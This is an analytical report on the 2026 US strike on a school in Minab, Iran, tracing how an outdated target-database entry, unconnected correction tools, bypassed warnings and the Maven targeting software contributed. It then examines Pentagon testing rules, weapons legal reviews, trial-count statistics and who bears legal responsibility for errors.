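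Published death tolls range from about 150 to 182. Early reports relied mainly on Iranian officials and state media. The Washington Post reported at least 175 dead, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed. A CNN report published by KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, listed 168 children and 14 teachers. But an Associated Press report published by Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, cites Iranian state media for a total of 168, so CNN's figures, which add up to 182, may have counted the teachers twice.

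Later counts are lower and agree more closely. A UN fact-finding mission reported more than 150 dead, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). According to the AP report, the mission counted at least 178 dead in Minab and a second strike combined. Of these, 22 died in the second strike, which leaves 156 for Minab. Iran's final count is also 156. Airwars (2026), in an assessment updated in October, lists at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.

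### An old entry on the target list

The compound in Minab was a deliberate target, one that planners select well in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure for such targets, based on interviews with former military leaders. US Central Command keeps a list of targets in Iran that the US has built up over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone did this for Minab.

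The building's military label was probably correct at one time. Satellite images show the building inside the compound's walls in 2013, but by October 2016 a new wall separated the two and the school had its own entrances. The label had therefore been wrong for at least nine years by the day of the strike. A football pitch was visible in 2017, and by 2018 the yard walls were pink and blue. The school also had a website, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

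CNN's sources said that Central Command created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Bloomberg reported in June that an American analyst had discovered in 2019 that the supposed naval facility was an elementary school and had recorded this in a digital tool. That tool was not connected to the official database from which the Pentagon prepares strikes, so the correction never reached commanders. At least two databases of analysts' remarks on imagery reportedly lacked the same connection. This account comes from a summary by the Russian outlet RT, which a forum user, E. Pluribus Unum (2026), reposted as *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School*. The summary is a weak source because it is secondhand and the original report relied on anonymous sources, though Bloomberg's later reporting also mentions gaps in the information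 about the site.

If the account of the 2019 note is right, US intelligence had the correct information for more than six years but had no way to get it from the person who knew to the people choosing targets. More sensors or a better image model would therefore not necessarily have helped.

The no-strike list, which covers places such as schools and hospitals, should have offered some protection. A former Pentagon employee told the AP, in an article carried by TribLIVE, that people there knew the list was out of date. He said the office responsible shrank drastically under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and that work on updating the list stopped. Captain Tim Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, denied reports that the command had only one person assigned to this mission, but would not say how many it had. An inspector general's report had also found that the military no longer had the people,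 tools or infrastructure to meet legal requirements for a working policy on civilian casualties and a centre dedicated to protecting civilians.

The false entry was years older than the cuts, but the cuts removed people whose work might have exposed it. Bloomberg reported in September that officials familiar with the inquiry counted the cuts among the causes.

### Warnings before the strike

In July, CNN reported, drawing on three sources, that senior commanders had received warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date (summarised in Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The warnings were part of the software in which staff develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Two of the sources said that commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a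 rush to provide targets for the start of the war, according to a later CNN article carried by KEYT. Bloomberg's sources described similar pressure, saying that President Trump had asked for an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which left less time to compile targets.

It is not clear how specific the warnings were. An alert on the school's own entry would have given a commander a good reason to stop. A general notice that thousands of entries needed checking would still have been a reason to delay, but it would have been much less useful because it would not have shown anyone where to look first. If the warning was general, the Pentagon would need to produce fewer and better alerts, as well as stop people from dismissing them.

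### The unpublished inquiry

The military opened a preliminary inquiry soon after the strike, and its findings had reached the press by 11 March. According to Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, the inquiry blamed a US "targeting error". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the formal investigation that followed. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike and, according to Bloomberg's sources, finished in April.

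Hegseth had promised a thorough investigation, but as of 23 October the Pentagon had not published the result, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) found that the military almost immediately had evidence of what happened. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN also reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review related to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

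The US has not formally accepted responsibility. Trump first blamed Iran, and in June he said he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American. The military acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the IRGC base, according to Airwars.

Much of what outsiders know about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, who may have reasons to prefer one explanation over another. Commanders look less culpable if the cause was unconnected databases than if it was ignored warnings. Both explanations may be true, but only the full investigation could show how much each contributed.

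### The dispute over AI

Reporters disagree about what part AI played. In March, Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on a list. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can process far more information than human reviewers and might have detected the new walls or found the school online.

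Six months later, Bloomberg reported that officials described the strike as a "cascade of preventable failures", including overreliance on AI, gaps in the information about the site, and the cuts to civilian-protection staff. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that the Maven Smart System had recommended the school site as a target.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The false military label almost certainly did not originate with Maven, since the compound had been a military site long before Project Maven began in 2017. But the software could have taken the old entry from the database, ranked it highly and presented it to staff as a current target. Albergotti's sources would then be right about where the mistake started, and Bloomberg's would be right that the software helped pass it on.

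Bloomberg's later sources probably deserve more weight on overreliance, because they were describing an investigation that had not finished when Albergotti wrote. Albergotti's argument about what AI could have noticed is also weaker than it first appears. A program that compares satellite images might well have spotted the new wall, but nobody is known to have run one on this building, and its success would not show what a different program did with the old label.

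David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This is likely, as Maven is designed to leave formal decisions to people. But it does not show how much the software influenced the decision, since an officer could have spent an hour on the evidence or approved a recommendation in seconds. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, told Albergotti there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics made a similar argument at a hearing in Washington in September.

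Investigators might be able to settle much of this from Maven's records. They would want to know whether the software ranked the school or only displayed it, whether the screen showed how old the information was, and how long each reviewer looked at it. They would also want to know what else the reviewers saw, since Maven can include document summaries by language models such as Anthropic's Claude.

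The most useful comparison would be with the same campaign planned without Maven. The old entry would probably still have been on the list, but planning would have been slower and fewer targets would have been ready for the first day. Staff might have had time to check this one, or left it out.

### Working software and a wrong target

A targeting system can hit a school even if every model in it does what its developers specified. Suppose a database wrongly lists a school as a naval building. One program copies the entry correctly, an image model detects a building at those coordinates, and a ranking model gives naval headquarters a high priority, as its designers intended. Each program would pass a test on its own.

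Testing them together would not necessarily help. If the testers take their right answers from the official database, which lists the school as a naval building, they will count the recommendation to strike it as correct. The reported accuracy check on Lavender may have had the same weakness.

Bad data also limits how much improving the software can help. In a hypothetical list of 2,000 targets, 98% of the entries are still correct, and the software handles 99.5% of those properly. About 97.5% of the targets are then right, and about 50 are wrong. Perfect software would still leave 40 mistakes, because those entries were wrong to begin with.

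Entries also go out of date at different speeds. An airfield may stay an airfield for decades, while a militia may leave a rented house within weeks. If 2% of a certain kind of site changed from military to civilian use each year, and no one updated a list that was accurate when compiled, only about 83% of its entries for those sites would still be right after nine years (0.98⁹). The rest would be civilian sites listed as military.

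Error rates per target also don't show how serious each error is. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If Minab had been the only wrongly identified target among them, the error rate would have been about 0.007%, far lower than that of any classifier discussed so far, yet that one error would still have caused the deadliest reported strike of the war. There were probably other wrongly identified targets. Emily Tripp, the head of Airwars, told Bloomberg that her organisation had tracked about 300 incidents of civilian harm in Iran, though it was hard to tell which were American and which Israeli. Civilian harm also doesn't always mean that the target was wrong.

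### Tests that might have caught it

Each of the reported failures at Minab suggests a test that the military could have run before the war, without firing anything.

| Reported failure | Possible test | What testers would count |
|---|---|---|
| The entry was years out of date | Compare each entry's last check with a time limit for that type of site | Entries past their limit |
| The correction sat in an unconnected tool | Enter dummy corrections in the tool and look for them in the official database | Corrections that arrive, and how long they take |
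| Reviewers missed the school | Plant former military sites in an exercise target list | Planted sites that reviewers reject |
| Nobody used the public listings | Match coordinates against public records of schools and clinics | Known schools found, and false matches |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Log and audit every skipped review | Targets struck after a warning but without a recheck |

The dummy correction is the easiest of these tests to run and would have directly revealed the gap behind the 2019 note. Testers could use the analysts' ordinary tools to mark some entries in a training copy as schools, then check whether the marks appeared on the planners' screens. They could not have found this fault by evaluating Maven's image models, because it lay outside them.

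The reported alerts suggest that some form of data-age check already existed and produced warnings. The weakness was that commanders could proceed despite them. A stricter design would block an expired entry until someone had checked a recent image and recorded the result. This need not be too slow. If 300 of 2,000 targets had expired and each took an hour to recheck, 30 analysts could finish in ten hours, and planners could attack the other 1,700 first. But a hurried officer might renew the date without checking the image, so testers would also need to sample the renewals.

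Planted errors would test the reviewers as well as the software. They belong only in exercises, because a missed one on a live list could lead to a real strike. The reviewers would have to work at wartime speed with the usual displays. Even if they caught all 50 planted sites, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, they would miss about one of 20 outdated civilian sites on a real list.

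Public records are useful because they do not depend on the official database, but they contain mistakes, and an opponent could list a barracks as a school. A match should therefore put the target on hold until someone investigates, rather than remove it automatically. The test would need to include schools with only a local-language website or a slightly wrong map position, because a program that finds only well-documented schools would give false reassurance.

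An audit of skipped reviews would measure how often people ignore the system's warnings, which a model test does not. It would also have shown senior officials before the war whether bypassing warnings was rare or normal. But the officers who order the audit may be the same ones who want targets quickly, so an outside body would need access to the logs.

### Changes since the strike

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The public description has little detail and includes no error rate for the new checks. In March, weeks after the strike, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which is meant to secure its long-term funding, as Hudson explains.

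Using AI to look for reasons not to strike makes good sense. Suppose a program checks 2,000 targets, of which 20 have become civilian sites. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag 117 targets, 18 of them correctly. Precision is again only about 15%, but here a false alarm only takes up an analyst's time. Analysts could probably review all 117 in a day or two.

The program would still miss two of the 20 civilian sites, and reviewers might look at those two less carefully because the software had found nothing wrong. The experiments on automation bias give reason to worry about this. Central Command could test for it by planting errors that the software is known to miss and counting how many the reviewers catch.

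An AI check also cannot use a correction it cannot access. If the analysts' tools remain unconnected to the official database, another note like the one from 2019 may be lost in the same way, and it is unclear from the published account of the changes whether anyone has connected them. Software cannot replace the staff who kept the no-strike list up to date, or stop a commander from dismissing its warnings unless the rules forbid it.

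Hudson proposes a different kind of rule, which would require a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause on 28 February, after the Minab strike, could have given analysts time to search the rest of the target list for other expired entries. Military planners would object that stopping mid-campaign gives the enemy time to recover. That is a serious drawback, but a narrower pause could cover only fixed targets with old information, while strikes on missile launchers and other urgent targets continued.

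### The duty to verify

Under the law of war, attackers must take precautions but need not be right every time. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these precautions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the main duties also apply in this war under customary law, which binds all states. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. The protocol also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a school is not being used for military purposes.

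"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking account of both military and humanitarian concerns. A crew with a minute to respond to an incoming missile can take far fewer precautions than staff planning an attack on a building. The building in Minab could not move, and the US and Israel chose when the war would begin, so they created much of the time pressure themselves. A defender of the strike could answer that surprise is valuable on the first day and that nobody can recheck thousands of sites at once. This argument would be stronger for an air-defence radar than for a compound that, according to Forensic Architecture, probably had administrative functions.

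The strongest defence is good faith. Courts and governments generally accept that commanders should be judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg applied this principle to the German general Lothar Rendulic, who had devastated northern Norway because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly, though mistakenly, believed the destruction was necessary.

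The good-faith defence is stronger for some people involved in the Minab strike than for others. The sailors who launched the missiles presumably received coordinates for an approved military target and had no means of checking them. A planner who saw only the official entry also has a reasonable case. The defence is much weaker for someone who read a warning that the information was out of date and approved the strike without a recheck, because that person knew the information might be wrong and chose not to find out.

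It is harder to apply to the military as a whole. The 2019 note was in the government's own files, and Reuters found the school using only business listings. If "reasonably available" meant only what was in one database, a military could improve its legal position by leaving its databases unconnected. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis of the strike, argues that the law of armed conflict requires militaries to learn and reform to prevent the next failure. On that view, a planner who relied on the database in February might be excused, but a military that did not fix the gap afterwards would find it much harder to claim good faith.

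The duty to suspend an attack may also apply. Iranian media reported from 1:47 p.m. that the destroyed building was a school, and Forensic Architecture concluded that US forces had a chance to reconsider before attacking again that afternoon. It is unknown whether the planners had seen those reports.

In September the UN mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. In law, indiscriminate attacks include those not directed at a specific military objective, so the term can apply even to a precision missile that hit its intended point. The mission rejected the idea that the damage came from a stray missile or from strikes on the compound next door. It found that the US had acted recklessly and, according to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere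 negligence".

The mission found that US forces meant to hit the building and were aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. It did not find that they knew it was a school and wanted to kill the people in it, though Anzalone's statement that the US "intentionally targeted" the school is easy to misread that way.

The mission's evidence has limits. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that it had interviewed 73 witnesses and used satellite images, video and 75 documents from the Iranian government, but had no access to the country (transcript in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). Those numbers cover the whole report, much of which concerns Iran's own violent repression of protesters. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, but in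 the responses quoted by the AP they attacked the Human Rights Council's record and did not explain how planners verified the target.

Human Rights Watch (2026) called in March for the US to investigate the strike as a war crime. The finding of recklessness would be much easier to defend if a named officer dismissed a warning attached to the school's own entry than if staff saw only a general notice about old data. The Pentagon's investigators interviewed the people involved, so they were in a position to find out which of these happened.

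## Testing rules, legal review and responsibility

The tests that might have caught the mistake at Minab would have required few resources, but it is not clear that any rule obliged the Pentagon to run them. Its main rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. A new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023.

### Testing under Directive 3000.09

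The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both need developmental and operational testing in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. The tests should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, keeps to the time and area its commander intended, and rarely fails. A weapon that cannot keep to those limits must stop the attack or ask its operator for instructions.

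If a weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. After the initial operational test, any further change must be tested to make sure critical safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that require more tests.

These requirements are sensible, but they contain no numbers. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels", not to the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. That definition is fair, but the directive does not specify an acceptable level. It leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

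### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, explains that this refers to broad decisions about how, when, where and why forces use a weapon. A person does not have to approve every shot. A commander who assesses an area and decides to launch a weapon there may have met the standard even if the weapon then operates autonomously.

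Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the phrase is unclear. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Congress that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote.

A flexible standard has some merit, since missile defence allows far less time for judgment than a planned strike. But the phrase is very hard to test. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, senior officials must verify that tests have shown it allows appropriate judgment, yet the directive sets no minimum time per decision and no share of wrong outputs that operators must catch. It requires displays that trained operators understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A system could meet all these requirements and still leave its operator 20 seconds per target, the time one officer reported spending on Lavender's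 results.

### Approvals, exemptions and waivers

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them are the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

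Four groups of weapons do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attacks by objects such as missiles
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers

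Exempt systems still need testing and legal review. A new air-defence system with an auto-fire mode like Patriot's would probably be exempt, although Patriot's record in 2003 shows how dangerous such a mode can be to friendly aircraft.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies if the Pentagon does not intend the weapon to act autonomously in any mode, even if its hardware could. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Commanders need approval to switch such a weapon to autonomous use, but testers who did not expect that use might not have tested it.

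It is hard to know how often the senior review happens. Human Rights Watch quotes a 2019 congressional research report that found no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a defense official declined to comment on individual systems. Every weapon up to then may have been exempt, or the reviews may have been secret.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing requirements. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes a warning that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise such directives without congressional approval. Congress has at least made it harder to do so quietly. Basumallik and colleagues list laws that require the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, report each waiver within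 30 days, and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

### Maven and the definition of a weapon system

The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". The Maven Smart System may therefore fall outside it, because Maven displays, ranks and passes on targets but does not fire anything. However, the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes systems that identify potential targets, cue them to operators and prioritize selected targets, which describes Maven's work well.

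The answer therefore depends on whether Maven is part of a weapon system, which the Pentagon's dictionary defines as a weapon together with the related equipment, services and people it needs to be self-sufficient. A Tomahawk does not need Maven to reach its target, because staff can supply the coordinates in other ways, so the more natural reading is that Maven falls outside the directive. Someone could still argue that once Maven sends targets directly to firing units, the software and the launchers form a single system.

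On the wider reading, the directive would require realistic testing and a legal review of Maven. It would not require senior approval on either reading, because people still select the targets. The need for senior approval therefore depends on who formally makes the decision, so software can influence thousands of strikes without requiring it.

The defence act for 2026 partly fills this gap by requiring the Pentagon to assess every AI system with at least 500 users a year, which would include Maven, with its 20,000 users. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon has until June 2027 to write the assessment framework and until January 2028 to finish the assessments, and that Congress set no minimum performance standard. Maven could therefore have supported an entire war almost two years before its assessment is due.

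### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says the new version should account for rapidly evolving AI and respect the chain of command. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so some of the 2023 rules may have changed.

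Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. The House draft of the 2027 defence act would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The Senate draft, which Basumallik and colleagues describe as much more detailed, keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not directly address waivers.

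### 299 trials without a failure

Any new version will still need a way to turn "sufficient confidence" into a number of tests. Suppose testers want to show that a system fails less than 1% of the time. If it failed exactly 1% of the time, the chance of n independent trials without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the testers need that chance to be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

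Testers need 299 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1%. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most one time in 20, not that the tested system is 95% likely to have a failure rate below 1%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
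| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Dividing three by the failure rate gives roughly the number of trials needed if no failures are allowed. To claim a failure rate below 1%, testers need 473 trials if they allow one failure and 628 if they allow two. They have to choose the number of allowed failures in advance, because a team that keeps adding trials after each failure gives a bad system more chances to pass.

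The 299-trial test is also hard for good systems to pass. A system that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of passing. A programme manager who is confident in a system should therefore prefer a longer test that allows a few failures.

A 1% failure rate may still be far too high. In 2003, Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties, which led the Air Force to restrict its use. To show in advance that the rate was below that level, testers would have needed more than 61,000 simulated friendly flights without a wrong shot.

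Trials vary enormously in the time and money they take. A model can classify 299 images in seconds, while a crew that spends ten minutes on each case needs about 50 hours. Hardly any military would fire 299 expensive missiles for one test, so testers have to rely on simulations and show that these resemble real firings.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 300 video frames, 30 from each of ten flights, and the detector makes no mistakes. If all the frames from a flight tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300. Ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

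### Updates and new conditions

The 299 trials are evidence about one version of the software. Maven's software changed about once every six days in the first ten months of American support for Ukraine. Most of those changes probably made it better, but an update that makes it better at detecting tanks can make it worse at detecting lorries. Without new tests, the developer has to argue that the old result still applies.

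Directive 3000.09 recommends automated tools for retesting software after changes. Automated retesting is practical for a model but not for a crew, which would need another 50 hours. But retesting every update on the same images would inflate the model's scores, as it does on the MSTAR dataset.

Test evidence becomes weaker when operating conditions change, even if the software does not. Suppose all 299 trials took place in clear weather, where the true failure rate is 1%. In service, one case in ten involves snow, where the system fails 40% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%, almost five times the rate in clear weather. To make the 1% claim separately for five kinds of weather or terrain, testers would need 1,495 trials without a failure, 299 for each.

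With a conventional missile, engineers can often use physics to estimate performance between the conditions they tested. This is much riskier with a trained model because, as Americans for Responsible Innovation warns, its behaviour outside its training conditions is not reliably predictable. Opponents make the problem worse by looking for conditions in which the model fails. If they learn that a detector misses launchers under a certain kind of netting, they can put that netting on every launcher.

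*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) concludes that testing a system once and using it indefinitely no longer works for AI models that change constantly. The alternative is to keep testing after fielding, which requires staff.

### Fewer testers and faster fielding

The Pentagon has been cutting the staff of its independent test office, DOT&E. Under Directive 3000.09, DOT&E oversees standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and judges the results. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. His memorandum justified the cut by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work that no law required. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

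A separate office, the Responsible AI Division, helps spread the Pentagon's guidelines on AI. It was allowed ten employees but had filled only three posts by February 2026, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon thought the other seven posts were unlikely to be filled.

Officials can also waive some tests. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board. Kane and Chaudhry explain that the board can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by statute. Congress requires some tests by law, including operational tests of the largest weapons programmes before full production. But Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so the board may be able to waive the tests that the directive requires. It is unclear whether the board has done so. The strategy also calls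 for the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release.

Hegseth defended this approach in January, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what people want. This is a serious argument. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that Maven had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. Joseph Votel, another former head of Central Command, told Schogol that the command once left much of its information unused because it had too few analysts. Some of that information might have revealed a family in a building or a threat to troops.

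Testing can also be too slow. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's testing policies so that troops would get weapons sooner (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025)).

Whether to field new software before testing it depends on how likely it is to work. Suppose staff now choose the wrong target 2% of the time, and the software would reduce this to 1% if it performs as advertised but raise it to 5% if it does not. Suppose also that staff would attack 1,000 targets while the software was being tested. Fielding it at once would avoid ten wrong targets if it works and add 30 if it doesn't, so skipping the test reduces the expected number of wrong targets only if the software is more than 75% likely to work. An update that has already done well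 in similar conditions may meet that standard, but a first deployment in a new country probably would not.

Kane and Chaudhry add that rushed systems can slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust and bypass a model with unknown failures. Something similar happened in Somalia, where analysts disconnected Maven's first models. Kane and Chaudhry also complain that Trump's June memorandum demands reliable AI without naming an office to ensure it or directing money to the work. That is slightly too harsh, since the memorandum orders the director of national intelligence and the defense secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, to submit standard testing methods within 120 days. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress pays for one.

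GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, counts 378 uses of AI across the department. GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, including automatic target recognition. According to NPR, six reported that their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. Identifying risks is a good sign, since testing is meant to find them. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because updates and new conditions quickly make earlier tests out of date. But ten projects, some at an early stage, are too few to represent all 378.

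### Weapons reviews and JSP 936

Lawyers who review new weapons also need test results. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its own rules require legal reviews of new weapons, and Directive 3000.09 also requires them for modifications to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Britain is a party, and its military lawyers carry out its reviews.

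A lawyer reviewing a target-recognition system needs to know its false positive rate in the places where forces will use it, because a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians there may be unlawful. For a rifle, the lawyer can usually rely on common knowledge. Article 36 does not specify what tests a state must run, how many errors are too many, or when an update makes an existing weapon count as a new one. It also does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely learn what evidence the lawyers saw.

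It is unclear whether Article 36 covers decision support, just as it is unclear whether the American directive covers Maven. The article's phrase "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and arguably includes software that helps to choose whom to attack. But a state that disagrees can skip the review.

Britain avoids this problem with a separate policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout British defence, from weapons to office software. Project teams must assess ethical risks early and keep the assessment up to date, and greater risks need approval from more senior people. Each major part of the ministry also appoints a senior officer responsible for its AI.

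| | Directive 3000.09 | Article 36 | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | New weapons, means and methods of warfare | All AI in British defence |
| Who must provide the evidence | The service developing or buying the weapon | The state | The project team |
| What they must show | That it works in realistic tests and is lawful | Whether the law prohibits its use | That it is safe, lawful, reliable and ethically acceptable |
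| When | Before development, before fielding and after changes | During study, development, acquisition or adoption | Throughout its life |

JSP 936 therefore has the widest scope, and it would apply to a British version of Maven even if that system was not a weapon. But it is an internal policy, which the ministry can change and largely enforces on itself. It also sets no general error limit, so a British project team has to justify its own figure.

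None of these reviews examines individual targets, so none would have caught the old database entry for the school in Minab.

### Who is responsible for an error

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody is fully answerable when a highly autonomous weapon makes a mistake. He reasoned that the programmers may have warned that the weapon could behave unpredictably, that the commander could not control what it chose, and that it makes no sense to punish a machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because in war someone must be justly responsible for each death.

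With decision support, a person always approves the strike, so the responsibility gap looks smaller. But the researcher Madeleine Elish warns that operators can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system over which they had little control, such as an analyst with 20 seconds to decide and a screen that does not show the age of the data. Responsibility gaps also arise without AI. Criminal law generally excuses an honest and reasonable mistake of fact, and nobody went to prison for the 290 deaths on Iran Air Flight 655. AI may make such cases more common by spreading the relevant knowledge among more people, none of whom knows enough to be guilty.

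To find out whether a case involves a real responsibility gap, investigators would need to know what each person saw, how long they had and what they could have changed. There is no gap if the records show that an officer dismissed a clear warning.

Governments mostly hold that commanders and states remain responsible. Directive 3000.09 requires anyone who authorises or operates these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Trump's memorandum also states that commanders remain "responsible and accountable", but that sentence concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy rather than mistaken strikes.

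One advantage of holding commanders responsible is that they can refuse to use a system, demand more tests or slow down an attack. But criminal law makes commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent, and a software error is not a crime by a subordinate. State responsibility is easier to apply because it does not depend on finding a guilty individual. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, though it did not accept legal liability. Government payments compensate families but may do little to change how officers behave.

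Holding commanders responsible requires a log of each strike that shows who approved the strike, which software version they used, what the software recommended, which warnings it displayed and how long the review took. The directive requires data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but does not explicitly require such a log. Without such records, Central Command could not tell whether AI had helped with the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq.

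Others propose that developers and test officials share the liability. Developers know the most about a model's weaknesses and can often fix them at the lowest cost. If they had to pay for some of the harm, they would have a reason to report that a model did badly in snow tests, even if it did well in the desert.

American law currently gives companies that build military systems strong protection from lawsuits. After the Flight 655 shootdown, relatives of some of the victims sued the government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims, reasoning that in combat the military owes no duty of reasonable care to those it attacks. The court extended this protection to the companies.

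A good reason not to hold companies liable for everything is that the military chooses the threshold, the targets and the conditions of use. In January 2026 the Pentagon also adopted a policy that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A company that has to give up control over how the military uses its product can fairly object to being held liable for a use it advised against, unless it hid a known fault.

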